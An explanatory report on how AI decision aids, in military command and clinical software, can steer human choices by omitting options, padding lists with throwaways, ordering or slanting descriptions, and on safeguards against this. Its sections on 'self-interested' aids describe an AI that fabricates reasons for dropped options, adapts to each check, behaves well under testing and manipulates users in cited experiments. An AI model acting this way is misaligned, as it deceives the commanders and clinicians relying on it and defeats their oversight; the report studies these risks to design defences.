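# Safeguards against steering of decisions through machine-curated option sets

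## How can whoever draws up the options steer the choice?

A decision aid is a system that prepares options or advice for a decision maker, the person who makes the choice and answers for it. Many aids search a large number of possibilities, discard most of them and present a short list, called the option set. The set is machine-curated when software does the searching and discarding. Flight-booking sites and online shops work this way, and military headquarters increasingly do too, where the options may be plans for an attack.

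Nobody can read through every flight or every conceivable plan, so somebody has to narrow the options, and a list that leaves out the bad ones helps. But whoever draws up the list can also shape the choice without giving an order or telling a lie. Steering here means moving a choice away from what the decision maker would have chosen if the full set had been fairly described. It can come from error or from the list-maker's own aims.

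### AI decision support for commanders

Armies have long relied on people to curate options. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that military staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the intelligence, logistics and terrain data that bear on a decision. Staff officers digest the material and draft candidate plans, called courses of action, and the commander picks one. AI systems have begun to take over this work. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, one system drafted courses of action in under a minute.

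Such software is usually called an AI decision support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define it by six functions: it takes in data of all kinds, generates insights for particular users, lets them build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares a common body of knowledge, and connects to existing systems. Option sets come mainly from the function that generates insights. The system might suggest to an artillery officer which units are best placed to engage a threat, or give a logistics planner a set of ways to resupply a unit that is running short.

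The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built around software from the company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it can propose and rank the aircraft or other assets for a given strike, and a former Maven technology chief has described language models helping analysts develop courses of action. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the agents do not select targets and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

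That assurance covers who picks from the list, but not how the list was made. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which analysts ask a system for targets. The system merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only assets already on station, and the system returns a revised plan with a larger blast radius. People make each formal choice, but every alternative they consider comes through the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover this kind of software, because such software is presumed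 to preserve human judgment.

### Four means of steering

Omission is leaving out an option that the decision maker would have wanted to consider. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) distinguishes it from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's recommendation too much weight. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the machine recommended it. With omission, the commander never sees the other targets and is left only to approve what is presented. The filtering can also start before any plan exists, when a system determines which data are relevant.

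An aid can also add inferior options that nobody expects the decision maker to take. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, wrote in memoirs excerpted in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation* that a department forced to offer the president a choice would typically set its preferred policy between "two absurd alternatives". In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who taught the Army's planning process, describes staffs accustomed to producing the one course of action they were told to produce, plus "two throwaways", the Army planners' term for such options.

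Kissinger's remark is also about order. The favoured policy usually sat in the middle, so a president who knew nothing could please every department by always choosing option two. An order effect is a change in people's choices caused only by an option's place in the list.

The remaining way to steer the choice is to slant the descriptions, using wording, labels, emphasis or scores that make an option look better or worse than it is. For example, one plan's casualty estimate may appear as a range and another's as a worst case, which skews the comparison even if both figures are accurate.

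### A simple model

A simple model shows why omitting options is so powerful. Let *X* be the full set of available options. The decision maker values each option *x* at *u*(*x*), and the aid values it at *v*(*x*). Here *v* describes which outcomes the aid's behaviour favours and does not imply that the aid has wishes or feelings. The aid shows a subset *S* of *X*, and the decision maker picks the option in *S* with the highest *u*. The decision maker's loss is the highest *u* in *X* minus the *u* of the option picked.

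The aid can obtain any option it likes by listing it only with options that are worse under *u*. The favoured option is then the best on the list, and a careful decision maker will choose it because of that care. (The single worst option in *X* has no worse companion, so the aid would have to present it alone.)

Suppose a commander has four possible plans:

| Plan | Worth to the decision maker (*u*) | Worth to the aid (*v*) |
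|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 55 | 100 |
| D | 40 | 30 |

The commander picks A from the full list. If the aid shows only C and D, the commander picks C and loses 35 points, while the aid's score rises from 10 to 100. Every statement in the briefing can be true, so an officer who checked it line by line would find nothing to correct. Ordinary quality standards might not help either. The criteria in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* require a course of action to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others. C and D could meet all five, and the criteria would not reveal that A was left out because they test only the plans on the list.

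In this model, adding a throwaway option, meaning one worse than C, never changes the pick of someone who reliably takes the best option listed, but it can help the aid supply the required number of options. If the commander insists on three plans and only these four exist, the aid has to include A or B. Its best list is then B, C and D, from which the commander takes B and loses 20. But if the aid can invent a plan E worth 20 to the commander, it can list C, D and E, and the commander chooses C again. With real people, throwaways may also affect the choice, because a mediocre plan looks sensible beside a bad one.

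Order and slanted description have no effect on the model's decision maker, who reads every value correctly. Replacing *u* with the value the decision maker perceives, which position and wording can shift, would let the model include these effects. Getting C chosen from the full list would then take a distortion of more than 35 points in C's favour relative to A, whereas omission can get C chosen without any distortion. A five-point bonus for being listed first would be far too small to get C chosen over A, but it would be enough to get a plan worth 88 chosen over one worth 90.

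The model makes the aid's task easier by assuming that the commander neither thinks of A unprompted nor asks what else was possible, and that the aid knows *u*. People who try to steer a decision sometimes misjudge *u*. From the Green Notebook's *A Lesson from History* (2023) recounts how the Athenian general Nicias, who wanted to stop the expedition to Sicily, gave the assembly a deliberately exaggerated estimate of the forces it would need, expecting it to put people off. In Thucydides' account, the Athenians voted for the larger force. An aid unsure of the decision maker's preferences can lower this risk by leaving out more options, and if it lists only C, it doesn't need to know *u* at all.

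### Flawed aids and self-interested aids

A bad list may come from a flawed aid that steers by mistake, or from a self-interested one that steers towards outcomes it favours and may adapt to the safeguards around it. It is often hard to tell which from the list alone. For example, a staff can include throwaway plans to push its favourite, but From the Green Notebook points out that it can also include them because it ran out of time.

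Suppose the developers in the four-plan example built the aid to rank plans by their worth to the commander. Its map data lack a new bridge, so it scores A at 50 instead of 90 and shows its top two, B and C. The commander picks B and loses 20. This error does not change in response to checks, so an officer who knows about the bridge can correct it, and so can a second system with newer maps. Such errors have many possible causes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists settings that differ from the training data, skewed reporting on enemy forces and the scarcity of data about war. It also warns that language models can fabricate justifications, so even an unintended error may come with a persuasive defence.

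A self-interested aid can adapt to each check. If it is told to show three plans, it adds E. If it is told to shuffle the order, it can comply fully, because C beats D and E in any position. If someone asks about A, it can produce a reason for having dropped it. Test results are also less informative for a self-interested aid than for a flawed one. A flawed aid's error rate on past cases is a fair guide to its error rate on similar future cases, but a self-interested aid may perform well whenever the stakes for *v* are low or the situation looks like a test.

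Real failures do not always fit neatly into one category. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish compromise by an adversary, misalignment (an aid pursuing objectives that differ from its operators' intent) and the biases of the people using it. An aid fed spoofed sensor data is flawed, even though an adversary caused the flaw. A model that someone has tampered with so that it behaves normally in testing but turns against its operators when triggered belongs with the self-interested aids. Their example of a system accidentally trained to prefer easily confirmed, low-value targets falls in between. It has a consistent *v* that differs from *u*, though no malice is involved, and whether it would also work around a safeguard depends on how capable it is and how it was trained. For choosing safeguards, whether an aid would work around them matters more than how it is classified.

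### An experiment with manipulative agents

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how far an aid with a hidden objective can move people. The 233 participants each worked through three hypothetical scenarios. About half the participants dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably did not exist, one with needless features beyond the budget, and one with a low price and a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

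All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers told a neutral agent to serve the user. They gave a manipulative agent a hidden target among the harmful options, with 100 points for steering the user to it, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A second manipulative agent had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

In the purchase scenarios, 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent ended in a shift towards a harmful option, compared with 28.3% with the neutral agent. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, but the results and the detailed tables both give the lower figures used here.) In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the manipulative agent a catalogue of tactics did not raise these rates. Only 13.2% of participants who discussed purchases with the basic manipulative agent mentioned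 signs of an ulterior motive, and 86.8% called it helpful. In Sabour and colleagues' classification of tactics, fabricated information accounted for only 3.9% of the agent's messages about purchases, far less than appeals to pleasure or changes of subject.

The 61% figure for harmful shifts includes moves from one harmful option to another, so it is not the share of people who gave up a good choice. The participants were online volunteers rating imaginary purchases, with no money at stake and no expertise to draw on, and the agents had their personality scores. We can only guess how a trained staff officer would fare. All four options stayed in view, in random order, so the experiment tested slanted description in conversation but did not test omission. It suggests that shuffling a list gives little protection once the aid can discuss the options on it.

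### Judging a safeguard

An assessment of any proposed defence should start with which of the four means of steering it addresses, since a fix for the order of options may do nothing about omitted ones. It should then consider how long the defence takes, because a commander with minutes to decide can't use a check that takes a day, however well it works. Every safeguard also assumes something about the aid, perhaps that its errors are accidental, or that it will answer truthfully when asked what it left out.

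Talbert wants systems to hide their confidence scores until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. This counters one kind of slanted description and takes very little time. It works on flawed and self-interested aids alike, provided the software that hides the score is outside the aid's control. But an analyst shown only C and D will still favour C. Talbert therefore also wants doctrine to require systems to present competing hypotheses and alternative targets. This addresses omission but slows decisions somewhat, and he accepts that such guardrails may have to give way in missile defence, where seconds count. The aid also still decides which alternatives to present, so while a flawed aid might well produce plan A under such a rule, a self-interested one could offer D and E.

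## Why is a missing option harder to notice than a slanted description?

A slanted description leaves something to check. If a briefing understates the fuel that plan C needs, an officer with the fuel tables can find the error by checking every line, because a briefing has a limited number of them. As the four-plan example showed, this check cannot reveal that plan A is missing. To find the gap, the officer has to think of plan A, or something close to it, and then work out that it beats the plans on the list.

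To state the condition exactly, let *K* be the options that the decision maker can think of without help. The decision maker will notice an omission only if *K* contains an option that is missing from the list *S* and has a higher *u* than everything in *S*. Suppose the aid lists C and D. An officer whose *K* includes A will ask why it is missing. An officer who can think of B but not A will notice that B is missing and choose it, since B is better than C, but B is still 20 points below A. An officer who can think of neither has no reason to believe the list is incomplete.

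An absence is therefore easy to notice when *K* is reliable. A pharmacist sees that a prescription lacks a dose because every prescription has one. A staff officer with a standard planning format will spot a plan that makes no provision for casualties. Both are gaps in a familiar pattern, but no form lists the plans that ought to exist for a new kind of battle. Reading someone else's list may also shrink *K*, because the listed items make others harder to think of.

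### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) tested how well people allow for items missing from a list. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system, such as a nuclear reactor, into branches. Theirs sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven main branches: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism or mischief, and "all other problems".

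*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a CIA book on errors of judgment, describes an experiment with experienced mechanics. One group saw a full tree of possible causes for a car failing to start, imagined 100 such cases, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

Deleting a branch does not make the faults it covers any rarer, so the second group should have moved all the cases from the deleted branches to "all other problems". Suppose the first group put 40 cases under those three branches and 10 under "all other problems". The second group should then put 50 under "all other problems". Heuer reports that the category grew by only half as much as it should have. In this example it would reach 30, and the mechanics would wrongly assign the other 20 cases to the remaining branches. The missing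 branches had a much greater effect on people who were not mechanics.

Expertise helped, but the mechanics still missed half of what was missing, even though the problem was simple, well organised and in their own trade, and they had a catch-all category in front of them. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still failed to adjust completely. Heuer expects gaps to be harder to recognise in intelligence work, where missing data is normal.

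The error has several possible causes. One is availability, since the words "all other problems" bring fewer specific faults to mind than the word "ignition" does. Another is ambiguity about where a fault belongs. Someone who thinks of a bad starter motor might file it under the battery. The third is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed people generating causes and sorting causes into categories. They found that availability was a broad source of error, that ambiguity added to the error where the tree's designers could not eliminate it, and that credibility explained none of the error.

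The null result for credibility bears on whether warnings would work as a safeguard. If people overlooked omissions because they trusted the list-maker too much, a warning that the list-maker might be biased should help. But if the missing items don't come to mind, suspicious readers will overlook them too.

These participants were estimating the frequencies of causes, not choosing among plans. The experiments are still the closest match to omission from an option set, because the researchers removed whole items from a list. If anything, the fault tree gave people more help than most option lists do, because it included a line reminding them that other possibilities existed.

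### Ignoring what one knows is missing

The mechanics may not have realised that anything was missing. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants exactly what the computer would hide from them, but many still ignored the hidden information.

The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average accurately. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before beginning.

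In one round the first number was 150, which pointed to a guess above 100. The screen then showed 110, 150 and 110 and hid the other two numbers. Under the rule, both hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was worth 70 on average. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group, whose screens showed a 70 in place of each hidden number, the median was 110, so difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain the higher answer.

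Participants differed in ways the median doesn't show. Across three versions of the experiment, 150 participants fell clearly short of the rational answer, and about a third of them behaved as though the hidden numbers did not exist. Telling people the true average after each round did not reduce the error. Neither did removing the bias from the sample by having the computer pick the hidden numbers at random; many people still averaged only what they saw. Enke concludes that for many participants the hidden numbers never came to mind. Neglect rose when the task was more complex, with more numbers to process or a more awkward set of possible values, even though a hidden number was no harder to work out.

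A short on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut neglect by about half, which is the most useful result for safeguards. Even a hurried decision maker could use such a reminder, since it takes seconds to read. However, the people it worked on could work out how many numbers were missing and roughly what they were. A line in a briefing about what the list might leave out could prompt an officer to start looking, but it would not supply plan A. The complexity result also suggests that officers with more to process will be less likely to look.

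### When people do notice

Consumer researchers use the term omission neglect for a broader insensitivity to missing information, including missing features and options. It leads people to form strong opinions on thin evidence. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) reviews the conditions under which people avoid it. Experts notice more omissions, as do people who receive a direct cue that something is missing and people who already have their own criteria for judging a product and so know what they need to find out.

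The paper's own experiments suggest that mood also matters. In the first, 39 students did a word-association exercise with either pleasant or neutral words, then read an advertisement that listed four merits of a pen but left out other important features, such as whether the ink smeared. Students who had worked with pleasant words rated their interest in buying 1.2 points lower on a seven-point scale. The researchers took this as a sign that these students had noticed the gaps. The sample was small and the inference indirect, but in later experiments people in a good mood were also more likely to want further information when the decision was important.

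Most of this research omits features of a product rather than the whole product, and a missing feature is easier to notice. If a table comparing plans gives casualty estimates for B and D but not for C, readers can see the empty cell in C's row. If plan A was left out entirely, it has no row, so the table still looks complete.

Omissions are not always harder for people to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed clinical notes containing planted mistakes and caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This is probably because physicians know what a note should contain, such as allergies, current medication and examination findings. A commander facing a familiar problem with a few standard solutions might do similarly well. The physicians' result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems,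 where a machine's wide search is most useful.

### Sponsored books

People are not necessarily good at spotting slanted descriptions either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software secretly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, at random. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that showed its suggestions in a swipeable row and ran on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

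The chatbot came in four versions. One put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third had the same instructions, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each sponsored book. The last had instructions to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were in fact sponsored. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

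| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If participants had chosen at random, about 20% of their picks would have been sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot tripled that share, with no significant difference among the five models. Labels and a warning doubled the detection score, but sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but didn't consider it when judging the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot argued for labelled books much as it had for unlabelled ones, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign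 of quality. Concealed persuasion was less effective, but it still changed far more choices than placement did, and fewer than one in six participants reported noticing any bias.

Placement had the lowest detection scores in the table, but it also barely changed what people chose. The search figure was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the chat figure was only slightly above it. Participants therefore had little steering to detect, so the low scores don't prove that quieter steering is harder to detect. The researchers also never removed books to steer anyone, so the evidence that omission is hard to notice comes mainly from the older experiments with fault trees and hidden numbers.

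The book study does show that slant also gets past most readers. But slant leaves a record that a checker can examine. Salvi and colleagues found in the chat transcripts that the persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others. It also attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books more often, by 55 percentage points. The participants had none of these counts and had agreed not to look the books up online, but an auditor with the same transcripts could repeat the analysis.

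The transcripts also show that slant can come close to omission. Adding caveats to rival books and giving them flat, perfunctory descriptions were the two tactics most strongly associated with a sponsored choice, ahead of praising the sponsored book. The chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, so these associations may not be causal. A flat description can be entirely accurate, which leaves a fact-checker little to correct, but unlike an omitted book, the neglected one still appears on the screen.

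Participants also showed little regret that could have alerted them to the persuasion. Before learning about the sponsorship, they could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had faced persuasion kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share keeping their books fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book may have suited its reader well. The experiment therefore measures how many choices the persuasion changed, not how much anyone lost. The stakes were also low, since participants chose one e-book in a session of about 11 minutes. They believed they would receive the book they picked, but because of a logistical problem the researchers paid them its price in cash instead.

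### Software that looks for gaps

A second AI system may not be a reliable check for omissions, because language models overlook them too, often more than people do. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked what the copy lacked. Models that were good at finding inserted text did far worse on deletions. Deletions were also harder to find when there were fewer of them, so a single well-chosen omission may be especially hard to catch. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially, but a reviewer of an option list does not know where the gaps are.

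Newer tests that are closer to real work have found the same pattern. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with an accurate note and a copy containing one error. They gave AI reviewers the transcript of the consultation and measured how well they could tell the two notes apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight reviewer designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or letting the reviewer vote several times did not improve detection of omissions well enough to be useful. Fox and colleagues argue that this is because asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check.

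Splitting that question into many small ones helped. The reviewer first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the accurate ones. This is an improvement, but the method still misses most omissions.

An assistant can take a similar step to reduce omissions, by deciding which points it must mention before it applies what it has stored about the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that this memory can cause assistants to drop facts a user needs for a decision, usually without notice. The rate of silent omission ranged from 7% to 49% across five models, and deciding the points first restored much of the missing content. These omissions mostly reflect a flawed assistant, but an attacker can also plant a web page that supplies the stored information.

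Checking for omissions this way requires a fuller record to compare against. The clinical reviewers had a transcript. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which tested AI models on misleading news previews, found that even large models often missed subtle omissions. Its more successful method compared what a reader would understand from the preview alone with what the wider context supported. A list of military options has no such record unless someone creates one, for example by logging the options the aid discarded or by drawing up alternatives without it. An aid can also write its own checklist of what a good list should cover. This may well help a flawed aid, because it has to consider each item separately, but a self-interested aid can write a checklist that its list already satisfies.

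## Is a list of options safer than a single recommendation?

One simple safeguard is to require a decision aid to show several options, so that the person still has to choose. In September 2022, US regulators adopted such a rule for clinical decision support software, which suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments to health professionals. They relaxed the rule in January 2026.

### The four criteria

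The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. Developers of device software may need the agency's authorisation before they sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
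2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The list rule came from the FDA's interpretation of the third of these criteria, none of which mentions a list. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA (2022) reasoned that software giving one specific answer directs a clinician's judgment instead of supporting it. The agency was worried about automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. It argued that this bias may be more likely when software shows a single answer, because the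 user may accept it without considering other information.

Software that listed the approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer could be exempt from regulation as a medical device, but software that used the diagnosis and biopsy results to name one drug was a device. A ranked list could also be exempt.

Showing a list was never enough, because the software still had to meet the other criteria. In one of the agency's examples, a ranked list of depression treatments counts as a device under the fourth criterion because clinicians can't see the full studies behind the ranking or tell which studies best match their patient.

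### What changed in 2026

The FDA (2026) still holds that software that gives a single specific output fails the third criterion. But it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would remain under FDA oversight.

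| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or unranked | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| One specific output | Device | Device, but no enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Time-critical decision | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | A reason to prefer lists | A reason to require independent review; the comparison with lists is gone |

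In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, on the FDA Law Blog, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the agency could withdraw this leniency at any time, since it did not change what the third criterion means. They also note that the agency made the changes without seeking public comment, and ask whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety.

Neither version exempts software for urgent decisions, however many options it shows. According to the 2026 guidance, a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The new leniency therefore covers software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but not events in the next 24 hours, and an alarm for stroke or sepsis still counts as a medical device. The same reasoning applies to a commander with minutes to decide, who gains little from a second plan without time to examine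 it. For urgent uses, the FDA relies on oversight of the software itself, and much of that oversight can happen before anyone needs to use the software.

### Artificial choice

Critics of the 2022 rule said it made developers "engineer artificial choice" even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Another law firm's commentary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), objects that the FDA's only cited source on automation bias is a 2004 aerospace paper. That paper is about time-critical systems, so it applies more directly to urgent decisions than to an unhurried choice between drugs.

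The argument for the rule is that a list leaves the clinician a choice. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the third criterion as a way of giving professionals several recommendations and letting them choose a course of action. A list protects their judgment only if it includes real alternatives.

A developer required to show a second option can pad the list with an inferior one. The software then complies with the rule, but its favoured option still wins, as plan C did in the four-plan example when the aid added throwaways. Padding can even make a list worse than a single recommendation, because a doctor who sees three drugs may assume that they have already been compared fairly, while a doctor who sees only one knows that the software has made a selection and may ask about others.

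The guidance does little to prevent this. In discussing the third criterion, both versions accept a list of options without requiring it to include every appropriate treatment. The agency warns against omitting material information, but the warning covers the software's inputs, not the options it lists.

A ranked list can also have the same effect as a single recommendation. The FDA's examples of acceptable output include a prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A doctor who always takes the first item on such a list will prescribe what single-answer software would have recommended, yet the 2022 rule treated the two designs differently.

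### Who decides that only one option is appropriate?

The 2026 policy gives developers less reason to pad a list, but someone must now decide when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define that term. In practice, developers will make this judgment first, when they design the software.

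Sometimes the software will choose, for each patient, whether to show a list or a single recommendation. One of the agency's examples is a diagnostic tool that may show several possible diagnoses, or only one when the others are "highly improbable". The tool itself estimates those probabilities. If it underestimates the probability of a rare disease, it can leave that disease out and also show a single diagnosis when the case calls for a list.

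Other examples stretch the idea of a single appropriate option. One tool assigns each patient with chronic back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical specialist, although both are recognised. Another drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes account of the patient's preferences, which would hardly matter if only one plan were appropriate. In an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) presented both tools as having "one clinically appropriate output".

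Whoever decides that only one option is appropriate has the same power to steer as whoever draws up a list. An outside authority could limit that power, for instance if a medical society's guideline named a single treatment for the patient's condition. The FDA expects software to draw on well-accepted sources, but the exception does not require any of them to rule out the alternatives. Clinicians must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation, but this helps them evaluate the recommended drug more than any drug the software leaves out.

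### Experiments with suggestions and lists

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes stronger evidence on single suggestions than the 2004 paper provides. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

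These results support the FDA's original concern about single answers, but the experiment had no group that saw a list. Lists influence doctors too. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, physicians read 16 case descriptions and had two minutes to write up to three diagnoses for each. Half also saw a list of the ten diagnoses an AI ranked most likely. A later analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, found that physicians with the list gave diagnoses matching the AI's significantly more often. Senior physicians and those who distrusted AI were more reluctant to adopt its suggestions.

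People may also treat a short list much like a single recommendation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave online participants questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence, in tasks ranging from reading comprehension to detecting deception. Some participants answered unaided, while others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Seeing the two answers raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's own 37.7%.

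Most of this gain came from questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, where the suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model had been wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. A second suggestion should help most in those cases, but when Xu and colleagues looked at individual answers, they found that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. The participants were not experts, and doctors might use a second suggestion better.

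Longer lists can also make people less accurate. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with 450 people on three classification tasks, including identifying objects in photographs. One group worked unaided, another saw lists of a fixed length, and a third saw lists produced by conformal prediction, a method that includes more options as the model's uncertainty increases. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but the variable-length lists were shorter on average.

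People were more accurate with the variable lists on all three tasks, with medium-sized effects. The shorter lists left fewer wrong answers to consider, and people could also judge from their length how certain the model was. Either could explain the improvement. This result favours the critics of the 2022 rule, since a requirement to show at least two options adds a wrong answer whenever only one is right. It also somewhat supports the 2026 policy of allowing a single answer in clear cases. However, list length is informative only if the model's uncertainty estimates are sound, and a self-interested aid could show a short list to look more certain than it is.

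### When narrowing the choice helps

In some settings, an aid can improve decisions by taking options away. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 online participants each play ten rounds of a wildfire containment game. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to extinguish on a 100-tile grid representing a forest, and then the fire spread at random to some neighbouring healthy tiles. The score was the number of healthy tiles left when the fire was out.

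An AI trained on the game scored every available action. The system rescaled the scores so that the best action got 1 and the worst 0, then offered the player only the actions with scores of at least 1 − *ε*. (It also added a small random boost to every score except the best.) With *ε* = 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and with *ε* = 0 the player had almost no choice. The other burning tiles stayed visible but faded, and the player could not select them.

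Players did best with *ε* at around 0.1, when they scored 29.65% better than players with a free choice. The game penalised players for each tile that caught fire, so they lost roughly 30% fewer tiles. They also did 2.31% better than the AI playing alone, a small but statistically significant difference. The AI was much better than unaided players, so removing its low-scoring actions prevented many mistakes. Players still improved the results slightly by choosing among the actions that remained.

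This result comes from one simple game and depends on the AI and the player having the same goal. The AI had trained to save the forest, and the players earned their scores by saving it. Suppose we apply the rule with *ε* = 0.5 to the four plans, leaving out the random boost. If the AI scores plans by their worth to the commander (*u*), A gets 1, B gets 0.6, C gets 0.3 and D gets 0. The list is A and B, and the commander picks A. If the AI scores them by their worth to itself (*v*), C gets 1, B gets 0.56, D gets 0.22 and A gets 0. The list is B and C, so the commander picks B and loses 20 points. Both lists have two plans, so the commander can't tell from their length which goal the AI used.

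The method includes a partial check on the AI's goal. Straitouri and colleagues designed an algorithm that tries different values of *ε* and keeps the one that gives players the best results. The values include one that leaves players a free choice and one that gives the AI near-total control, so with enough trials the chosen value should do at least about as well on average as the person or the AI alone. If the AI consistently pursued the wrong goal, players would tend to do better with more options, and the algorithm would raise *ε*.

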